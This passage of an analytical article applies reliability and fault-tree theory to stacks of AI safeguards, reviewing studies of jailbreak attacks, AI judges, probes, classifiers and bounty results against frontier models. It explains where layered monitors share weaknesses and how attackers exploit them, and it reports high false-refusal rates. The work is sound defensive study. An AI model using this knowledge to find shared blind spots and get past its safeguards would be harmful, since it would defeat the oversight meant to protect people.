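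Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, with 99 percent confidence.

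Every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so a shared education at one university did not explain the result. Some of the mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that certain parts of the problem might be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

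Knight and Leveson were careful about how far their finding extends. It came from one application and from short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not conclude that N-version programming fails. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of making inaccurate statements about the study. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, majority votes among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

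In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding agents with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

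The programs in both experiments were written to the same specification, whereas a classifier and a monitoring team do different jobs and so are less likely to make identical mistakes. But the experiments suggest that layers built by different people or different models may still not fail independently.

### Deliberately different designs

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from the same population, so it overestimates how often programs designed to differ will fail together. Littlewood and Miller removed this restriction in 1989. In their version, as Littlewood and colleagues describe it, each program is developed by its own method, so an input can be hard for one program and easy for the other. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both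 programs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

In the earlier example, both safeguards missed more requests in the same half, and the joint miss rate was 0.0164. Suppose instead that the second safeguard has the opposite weakness, missing 0.18 of the requests that are easy for the first and 0.02 of those that are hard for it. Each still misses 0.1 overall, but the joint miss rate is 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.0036, which is lower than the 0.01 expected if their misses were independent.

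Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and the one experiment they cite that produced it was rather contrived. Littlewood and Miller's more useful result applies where one working program is enough and the methods are equally good on average. In that case, a designer should use as many different methods as possible and spread them evenly. This does not always hold for majority voting, but AI safeguards are closer to the case where one working program is enough, because a request usually has to get past every layer.

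A weak layer can add less protection than a strong one, even if its failures are independent of the other layers' failures. If a classifier misses 1 percent of requests, adding a second, equally good classifier with a correlation of 0.4 gives the joint miss rate of 0.0041 calculated earlier. Adding an independent layer that misses half of all requests instead gives 0.005, which is slightly worse.

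### Common causes and correlation in a fault tree

A common cause and a correlation can produce the same joint miss rate but different cut-set orders. Let X1 and X2 be the failures of two layers. If they are correlated, the harm still requires both, so the only minimal cut set is X1X2 and its order is two. Correlation makes that cut set more probable but doesn't change the number of events in it.

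Now suppose the analyst identifies an event, C, that defeats both layers, and adds it to the fault tree as a separate basic event. C is then a single point of failure, like the power feed behind the two pumps, and the order of the smallest cut set falls to one.

| How the two layers fail | Minimal cut sets | Order | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | X1X2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| With a correlation of 0.4 | X1X2 | 2 | 0.046 |
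| Through a common cause, C, or separately | C; X1X2 | 1 | 0.046 |

In the last row, C has a probability of about 0.043 and each layer independently misses 6 percent of the remaining requests, so each layer's total miss rate is still 0.1. Test results that recorded only which requests each layer missed would look the same for the second and third rows, so the analyst has to investigate why the layers missed them.

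An event that defeats both layers by itself, such as a jailbreak or an outage that disables both classifiers, belongs in the tree. When some requests are only harder to catch, each layer still has to fail. In the shared-difficulty example, even a hard request has only an 18 percent chance of getting past each layer. If that chance were close to 100 percent, difficulty would be a common cause. The example of the thief who retrains a stolen model requires the same judgment, since a step there stopped counting as a barrier because it was nearly certain.

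An analyst who treats an identifiable common cause as correlation will report too high a cut-set order. But even an order of two is little comfort if the layers' misses are strongly correlated, because the joint miss rate may be several times the product of the separate miss rates. Once C is in the tree, the analyst should base any remaining correlation only on failures that C did not cause, to avoid counting the same misses twice.

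### Attackers who search for shared misses

These models weight each input by how often it arrives. That suits accidents, but attackers choose their inputs. In the shared-difficulty example, the joint miss rate is 0.0164 for a random harmful request. An attacker who works out which requests are harder to catch and sends only those succeeds with probability 0.0324 per attempt. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. With independent layers and a joint miss rate of 0.01, that chance would be 63 percent.

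A rare shared miss is also more serious when someone is looking for it. If one input in a billion gets past every layer, a user is very unlikely to send it by chance, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and pass it on.

An attacker who can defeat each layer separately may still be unable to defeat them all together, because one layer may catch the input that defeats another. Earlier layers can also change what later ones receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish how often layers fail when attackers target each one separately, how often they fail on the same input, and how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system. None of these rates can substitute for another, so a developer has to attack the complete system to learn how it performs under attack.

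Critics could go further and argue that studying correlations is pointless because an intelligent adversary, whether a person or a future AI system, can make layers fail together even if they would normally fail independently. On this view, methods from fields without intelligent opponents give false reassurance about powerful AI.

The objection is sound for correlations on ordinary requests, since an attacker will not keep to ordinary requests. But security researchers met a similar argument long before it arose for AI. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) reply that deliberate attacks still involve uncertainty, because the attacker does not know all of the system's weaknesses and the defender does not know who will attack, how or when. They see similar uncertainty in software failures, since nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which faults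 remain. They therefore reject engineers' earlier claim that probability could not apply to these failures because a faulty program always fails on the same input.

They also use the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet to show that the value of redundancy depends on the attack. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. If all the servers share a defect that opens a back door, breaking into 13 takes little more effort than breaking into one. If corrupting a single server can subvert the rest, extra servers only give the attacker more places to start. Each minimal cut set for losing all the servers has 13 events in the first case, making its order 13, and has order one in the other two.

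For two systems that detect intruders, Littlewood and Strigini use the same covariance formula as Littlewood and Miller, but average over possible attacks instead of ordinary inputs. They recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. A designer can then use what they call tailored diversity, making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

This can work even against an attacker who chooses the type of attack. Using the earlier numbers, suppose two layers each miss 0.02 of one type and 0.18 of another. The attacker picks the second type, and 0.0324 of those attacks get past both layers. If the second layer has the opposite weakness, only 0.0036 of either type get through, so changing type gains the attacker nothing. Both pairs have the same average miss rates, so the ninefold drop in the attacker's success comes from how the layers'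 failures are related.

That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently within each type. Littlewood and Strigini also give a limit that holds without this assumption. Two layers together cannot miss more attacks of one type than the better layer misses alone, so the limit here is 0.02 for both types. This limit is an average over attacks of each type, so an attacker may still find a particular attack that both layers always miss.

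Once someone has found an input that reliably gets past both layers, the harm no longer requires two separate failures. The analyst should then draw the attacker's discovery as a basic event, even if the layers' failures on ordinary requests were uncorrelated. The probability of that event depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 0.0324 chance of success, an attacker banned after ten attempts has about a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who gets 100 attempts has about a 96 percent chance. An attacker who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts even if each account is banned after ten.

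## What measurements of safeguard stacks show

Two studies from 2026 measured how correlated the failures of real safeguards are, which the formulas for correlated failure don't specify. One tested five safeguards on a fixed set of dangerous actions and counted how many actions they missed together. The other attacked seven safeguards around two small models, first one at a time and then as a stack.

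### Rules and AI judges

AI agents can run commands for users, and a single bad command can delete a company's database. Developers therefore often check each action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such checks on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to be labeled "block".

One layer was a set of 174 rules from AgentTrust, a safety tool that Yang had developed. The rules check the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four layers were AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5), which read the action and give a verdict. All five layers assessed the same actions, and nobody rewrote the actions to get past them.

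Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 dangerous actions. They both missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases (29 actions), compared with the 1.1 percent expected if they failed independently. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4 percent by itself, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3 percent (seven actions), close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence. Replacing Haiku with the rules cut the share of actions missed by both layers by about three quarters, even though the rules missed more actions on their own.

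Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. (For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product.) If that mean is g, then n independent layers have a joint miss rate of g to the power n, and solving for n gives:

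multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so the geometric mean of their miss rates is also 59/560. Their score is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), which is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. The second judge therefore counts as about a third of an independent layer. The rules and Opus score 2.06, slightly above two, because they missed slightly fewer actions together than independent layers would.

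This score measures how much requiring a second failure reduces the probability of harm. It differs from cut-set order, which is two for both pairs because a dangerous action gets through only if both layers miss it.

Any of the layers could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The figures above count a referral as a catch. Yang's strict definition counts it as a miss, because the experiment had no reviewer to stop the action. Under that definition the scores are:

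| Stack | Layers | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges (six pairs) | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 3 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four AI judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one AI judge (four pairs) | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and four AI judges | 5 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together were worth less than the rules combined with any one judge. The last row is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.8, because only two actions got past all five layers.

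The floor is the score a stack would have if its failures overlapped completely, so that every layer missed whatever the most accurate layer missed. It equals one only if all the layers have the same miss rate. The strict and lax classifiers in the earlier example score 1.33 together, even though the lax one adds no protection. Yang found an extreme case in a simple blocklist that missed 85.7 percent of the dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, it had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so its scores of 1.91 to 1.97 were close to those of independent layers but also close to those of complete overlap.

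### What one more layer catches

A developer adding a layer will mainly want to know which dangerous actions it would stop that the existing layers miss. Under the strict definition, the three Claude judges together missed 32 actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rule layer caught 28.

When referrals to a human count as catches, the three Claude judges missed 26 actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 21 and the rules caught 22. A fourth judge then looks almost as useful as the rules, but it looks less than half as useful when referrals count as misses. The results differ because GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent with referrals counted as catches and 9.8 percent without. The choice of definition reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time counting referrals as catches favored the judge with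 the most referrals.

Whether a referral should count as a catch depends on whether someone reviews it in time to stop the action. In a fault tree, that reviewer is another layer, whose failure is its own basic event. Counting every referral as a catch assumes that the reviewer never fails, so an analyst who does this and also lists the reviewer as a layer counts the same protection twice.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it lowered the joint miss rate. Yang added cloud computing rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent under the strict definition. But the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed, so the joint miss rate stayed the same.

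The rule layer performed much worse on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6 percent of the dangerous actions in each of the first two of Yang's three collections. AgentTrust's developers had tuned the rules on one of these and added rules after seeing misses in the other. The rule layer missed 52.9 percent in the third collection, which covers areas that the standard rules do not target, such as cloud accounts and databases. A layer with that miss rate would only about halve the number of dangerous actions that get through, even if it were fully independent of the other layers.

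Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they are independent. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang specified a test of independence, which required that a miss by one layer change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed after correction for running four tests. With referrals counted as catches, three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if they were independent. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as evidence because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which clearly tend to miss the same actions, also passed.

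The gap between the two kinds of pair held up in several repetitions. During the main experiment, the service answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with an older version, Opus 4.8, and usually recorded the switch only in the log. Yang then repeated the work with the model versions held fixed. Individual miss rates changed, in one case from 95 actions to 21, but pairs of judges still overlapped heavily, while the rules and judges did not. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as they did with one another.

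The gap was smaller on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. Every layer missed most of the snippets, and the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between the floor and independence. Most of that overlap was associated with snippet difficulty.

### Three questions about a stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks using automated attacks that adapt to the safeguard they face. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that refuses relatively few harmful requests. They chose it because safeguards must sometimes fail before anyone can measure whether they fail together. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more.

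Each model had seven safeguards. Two were filters that checked the wording of a request for statistical oddities, and two were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The fifth was a guard model, a separate AI system that classified both requests and answers. The other two were an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse and a wrapper that ran several altered copies of a request and took a majority vote. For each of 100 harmful tasks, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call behaviors, the attack searched three times for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and obtain the model's help.

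Results like these can answer three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Is the same behavior vulnerable behind each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts chosen for it |
| Do the safeguards miss the same prompt? | Run one set of prompts past every safeguard |
| How often does an attacker defeat the whole stack? | Attack all the safeguards together |

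Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because one safeguard may block the prompt that defeats another, and some safeguards alter the request before the next one receives it. Even a full list of the prompts that two safeguards both miss would not give the success rate against the stack, because an attacker facing the stack will search for new prompts. Yang's experiment measured shared misses on actions that nobody had adapted.

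### Vulnerable behaviors and missed prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the safeguards on Vicuna failed on the same behaviors. They listed the behaviors that the attack elicited despite each safeguard and correlated the lists. The correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. By themselves, these figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

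However, the researchers also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguards, and the lists from those runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear about as correlated as these pairs. Five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, but the correlation between two unprotected runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The experiment gave no evidence that a shared weakness made any particular pair of safeguards more correlated than using the same attack and behaviors already would.

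Much of the correlation arose because some behaviors were easy to obtain from Vicuna regardless of the safeguard. This is the shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model produced each behavior, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. Using a second statistical method, they attributed 83 percent of the correlation to difficulty. On Llama-2, the adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34 percent. For the AI judges, Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the correlation, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. Neither study could identify the cause of the rest.

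An AI grader classified which of the model's answers were harmful. When it graded the same answer again, its verdict changed 4.7 percent of the time. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers by hand, mostly those that were hardest for the grader. With those labels, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair was above it, so the main conclusion did not depend on the grader.

To measure shared misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from their attacks past every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly one because neither blocked any prompts. A correlation of one would otherwise suggest a common cause, like the power feed behind the two pumps. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

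A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet the attack succeeded on almost exactly the same prompts with the probe as without it. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this only because they also ran the prompts on the unprotected model, and they recommend that other researchers do the same.

### Attacks on the assembled stack

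A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict the stack's failure rate by counting the behaviors on which every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the result of attacking the full stack. They also tested the stack without its guard model, because the guard stopped so many attacks that it left few successes to compare.

| Model and stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Strongest safeguard alone |
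|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, seven safeguards | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| Llama-2, seven safeguards | 0.003 | 0 of 300 attempts | 0.013 |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The prediction was too optimistic for both six-safeguard stacks. On Vicuna, a developer relying on separate tests would have expected the stack to cut attack success by 0.174 compared with its best member, but the actual reduction was 0.074. None of the four safeguard pairs tested on Vicuna did better than its stronger member alone. Too few attacks succeeded against the seven-safeguard stacks to show whether the prediction was right.

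Nearly all of the full stack's protection on Vicuna came from the guard model, which by itself cut attack success from 0.74 to 0.03. But the guard hardly helped against a second kind of automated attack, reducing its success only from 0.22 to 0.19. The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first, so it should have succeeded less often. It did so against the other six safeguards, but it succeeded more often against the guard.

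A fault tree based on the first attack would give the guard's failure a probability of 0.03. Its probability for every cut set containing that failure would be about six times too low for the second attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's measured strength is specific to a particular combination of stack, attacker and model.

### The cost in false refusals

Each layer that can block a harmful request can also block a harmless one. The fault tree for wrongful refusals has an OR gate where the tree for harm has an AND gate, so a false alarm in any layer is a single point of failure. Adding a layer may raise the number of failures required for harm, but it also adds a way for a harmless request to be refused.

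Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often the safeguards led to refusals of harmless prompts, using 100 that were matched to their harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them without any safeguards, and between 8 and 39 with one safeguard at a time. It refused 60 in at least one of the seven single-safeguard tests, so the full stack was predicted to refuse 60. The stack refused 83, which included all of those 60 and 23 that had not been refused in any of the seven tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions, since the instruction to refuse and the majority vote both change how the model responds. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusal.

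Correlation between safeguards increases joint misses but reduces false refusals. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, the predicted false refusal rate would have been 0.81. It was 0.60 because they tended to refuse the same prompts. A developer who picks very different layers to reduce joint misses may therefore cause more false refusals, although in this stack the interactions more than canceled the benefit of the overlap.

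The 83 percent refusal rate comes from harmless prompts that were far from typical. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable safeguards to block about 1 percent of a general collection of instructions. At that setting, one probe blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones. How often a stack refuses harmless requests therefore depends heavily on what its users ask about, and most of these refusals would affect people with legitimate work in sensitive subjects.

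Layers can also be combined without giving each one a veto. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied AI monitors that approve or block payments, using different records as evidence. Attacks that reliably fooled monitors into approving a fraud affected only the monitors that read the same record. Requiring approval from monitors that read at least two different records was as safe in the test as the best rule that only counted votes, but it blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments rather than 7.4 percent. Those figures come from twelve small models, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern of shared failure on frauds.

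### How many layers the stacks were worth

Yang's formula, applied to Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack success rates on Vicuna, gives a rough comparison. The six safeguards other than the guard model score about 1.7, above a floor of 1.3. Adding the guard model raises the score to about 4.8, but it also raises the floor to 4.5 because the guard is so much stronger than the rest. Each stack is only about a tenth of the way from its floor to full independence. Yang's pairs of judges were between 8 and 33 percent of the way under the strict definition, and the pairs of rules and judges were between 86 and 110 percent.

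These scores aren't fully comparable because Alotaibi and Ahmed's rates come from separate attacks instead of one set of inputs, and each rate includes refusals by the same underlying model. Still, in both studies the number of layers was a poor guide to how much protection they gave. Research on AI judges outside security has found a similar pattern by measuring how many independent votes a panel is worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 votes for ten judges, and Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 for nine.

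Developers could not apply either study's numbers to a frontier model. Vicuna and Llama-2 are three years old and tiny by current standards, and several of the safeguards around them had almost no effect. A gap between predicted and measured success is more likely to exist for frontier models too, because attackers can adapt and safeguards can interact in any stack. But the evidence for the size of that gap comes from one set of safeguards, two models and one main attack.

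The method also works less well as safeguards improve. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviors, and the baseline correlation between pairs of runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. With so few successes, different outcomes on a few behaviors can change the result completely. Attacks on a well-protected frontier model would succeed even less often.

Yang's judges are recent models, so age matters less there. The test cases are a larger problem. People or AI models wrote the actions as examples of danger, and for the third collection the researchers kept only cases where a human reviewer agreed with the original label, which favors clear-cut cases. Yang also warns that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Pattern-matching rules probably suit commands better than conversation, because a command to delete a database has a fairly predictable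 form, while a request for help with a pathogen can be worded in countless ways. A rule layer around a chatbot might therefore miss far more than 13.4 percent.

### Tests of current models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides some evidence about how the layers around a recent model fail together. It compares a probe that reads a Claude model's internal activity with separate classifier models that read the text, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

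This fits Yang's finding that layers of different kinds overlap less. However, the exchanges came from a fixed collection, and nobody had adapted them to this probe. A probe that does well on a fixed collection may still fail against an attacker who targets it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's better probe blocked 89 of 100 ordinary harmful requests on Vicuna but none of the prompts from their main adaptive attack.

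In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Its false-refusal rate was therefore far lower than that of Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, though it was measured on ordinary traffic instead of difficult test prompts.

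The arrangement saves computing power but changes the cut sets. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, the classifier never checks it, so a single miss defeats both layers. The same problem arises when human reviewers see only the accounts that automated checks have flagged. The developers reduced the risk by making the probe easy to trigger, so it sends on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system flags for refusal. Refusal training remains a separate layer.

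Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the complete system, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. These results are good evidence about the stack as a whole, but one serious weakness is far too little data to calculate how the layers' failures correlate.

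Other published results cover either one layer or the whole stack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of refusal training, classifiers and later detection of misuse around GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusal training's miss rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. Readers can't calculate a joint miss rate from the announcement because it doesn't give the share of the requests Astra didn't refuse that the classifiers would stop.

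The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the complete safeguards of four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the testers found none. These estimates help compare developers, but a high cost could come from several moderately good layers or from one excellent one. A stack that relies on one excellent layer would be far more exposed to a new attack on that layer, as Vicuna's was when its guard model was tested against a different attacker.

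Developers have no common method for reporting such results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective. To measure joint misses, a developer would have to run every layer on each test attack, even after one had blocked it, because in normal operation the first block hides what the later layers would have done. The developer could then publish how many attacks each combination of layers missed, alongside the success rate of attackers who faced the whole stack.

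## Whether one universal jailbreak defeats every layer

The safeguards around a hosted model have order one if a single reusable method takes an attacker all the way to serious harm. A universal jailbreak looks like such a method, but it is one only if five premises hold:

1. It gets past refusal training.
2. It also gets past the input and output classifiers.
3. It lets the attacker avoid account monitoring and bans for long enough to finish.
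4. It works on every topic the attacker needs help with.
5. The answers it produces are good enough to cause the harm.

If any premise is false, defeating every layer requires another failure, so the minimal cut set grows. The table shows its order when exactly one of the five premises is false.

| Premise that fails | What the attacker needs besides the jailbreak | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 |
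| Gets past refusal training | The model gives the help for some other reason | 2 |
| Gets past the classifiers | One or both classifiers miss for some other reason | 2 or 3 |
| Avoids monitoring and bans | Monitoring fails for some other reason | 2 |
| Covers every topic needed | Another method for each kind of help it does not cover | 2 or more |
| Gives good enough answers | Expertise, or another source that fills the gaps | 2 |

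Each premise that fails adds an event to the cut set. A method that beats refusal training and both classifiers, but leaves monitoring in place and gives poor answers, belongs to a cut set of order three. The jailbreak J in the earlier worked example failed only on monitoring, so its cut set had order two. An extra event counts only if it is uncertain. A trained chemist can correct the model's mistakes without another source of expertise, so for that attacker the last row returns to order one.

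### Four meanings of "universal"

A jailbreak can be universal across requests, layers, models or users. Testers nearly always mean across requests, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Neither definition requires a jailbreak that works in chemistry to work in cybersecurity too.

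The choice of threshold can decide whether a developer reports a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues reported none for the system they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because no method got detailed enough answers to all eight test questions. But they reported one serious weakness, which must have yielded answers to at least six of the eight to meet their threshold. Elsewhere they describe universal jailbreaks as working on a majority of the target questions, and this weakness arguably fits that description.

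A jailbreak reduces the number of layers that have to fail separately only if it works across layers. A method that beat every layer would need no second failure, even if it worked for only one request.

A jailbreak that works across many kinds of requests can also shorten a cut set when the harm requires several kinds of help. Suppose a cyberattack requires three kinds, and the attacker has only narrow jailbreaks, each of which defeats every layer for one kind. The attacker needs three jailbreaks, so the cut set has order three. A single jailbreak that defeats every layer for all three kinds would reduce the order to one. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic likewise notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harm that takes several.

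If a harm requires only one kind of help, a jailbreak's breadth doesn't affect the cut-set order. A narrow jailbreak can then be a single point of failure for a narrow top event, such as the discovery of one critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft allows for this case by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if a specific output is severe enough by itself, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

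Whether a jailbreak also works on other models does not affect the cut-set order for any one model. It matters when the top event is that at least one leading model gives the help, because the fault tree then has an OR gate with one branch for each model. The order of the whole tree is that of the weakest model, whether or not the same jailbreak works on the others. If one jailbreak worked on all of them, withdrawing just one model would be pointless.

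A jailbreak that is universal across users works from any account, so whoever finds it can share it, and a banned attacker can resume from another account. This makes the harm more likely without changing the number of failures required. A jailbreak that worked only from a vetted account would add an event to the cut set, because the attacker would first have to obtain such an account.

### Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

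Anthropic has published the longest record of attempts to beat refusal training and classifiers together. In the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a Claude model guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. Nobody got answers to more than six with detail similar to an unrestricted model's.

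Anthropic traced one entry that looked like a universal jailbreak to a fault in its own software, which let a little text through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An analyst would draw that fault as a separate basic event, because it weakened a layer even though the classifier still flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should attack the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

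That prototype refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So a single method could defeat refusal training and both classifiers, at least on the systems of early 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 study compared four generations of the classifiers using the same thresholds. A jailbreak that worked on six of the eight questions counted as a serious weakness, and one that worked on all eight counted as universal.

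| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

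The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates, and the one against its successor took 100 hours. But the zeros in the last column depend partly on who was testing the systems. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The newest system may well be the strongest, but these counts alone do not establish it, because the single weakness found in it came from the fewest attempts. At the third system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would turn up one weakness or none about 48 percent of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12 percent of the time.

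### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). The time its experts took to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

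AISI's 2026 results for OpenAI's models show no clear further rise in the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak. Its experts needed six hours for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

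AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July 2026 test. This is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's experts attacked pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker who combines known techniques automatically. FAR.AI says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models.

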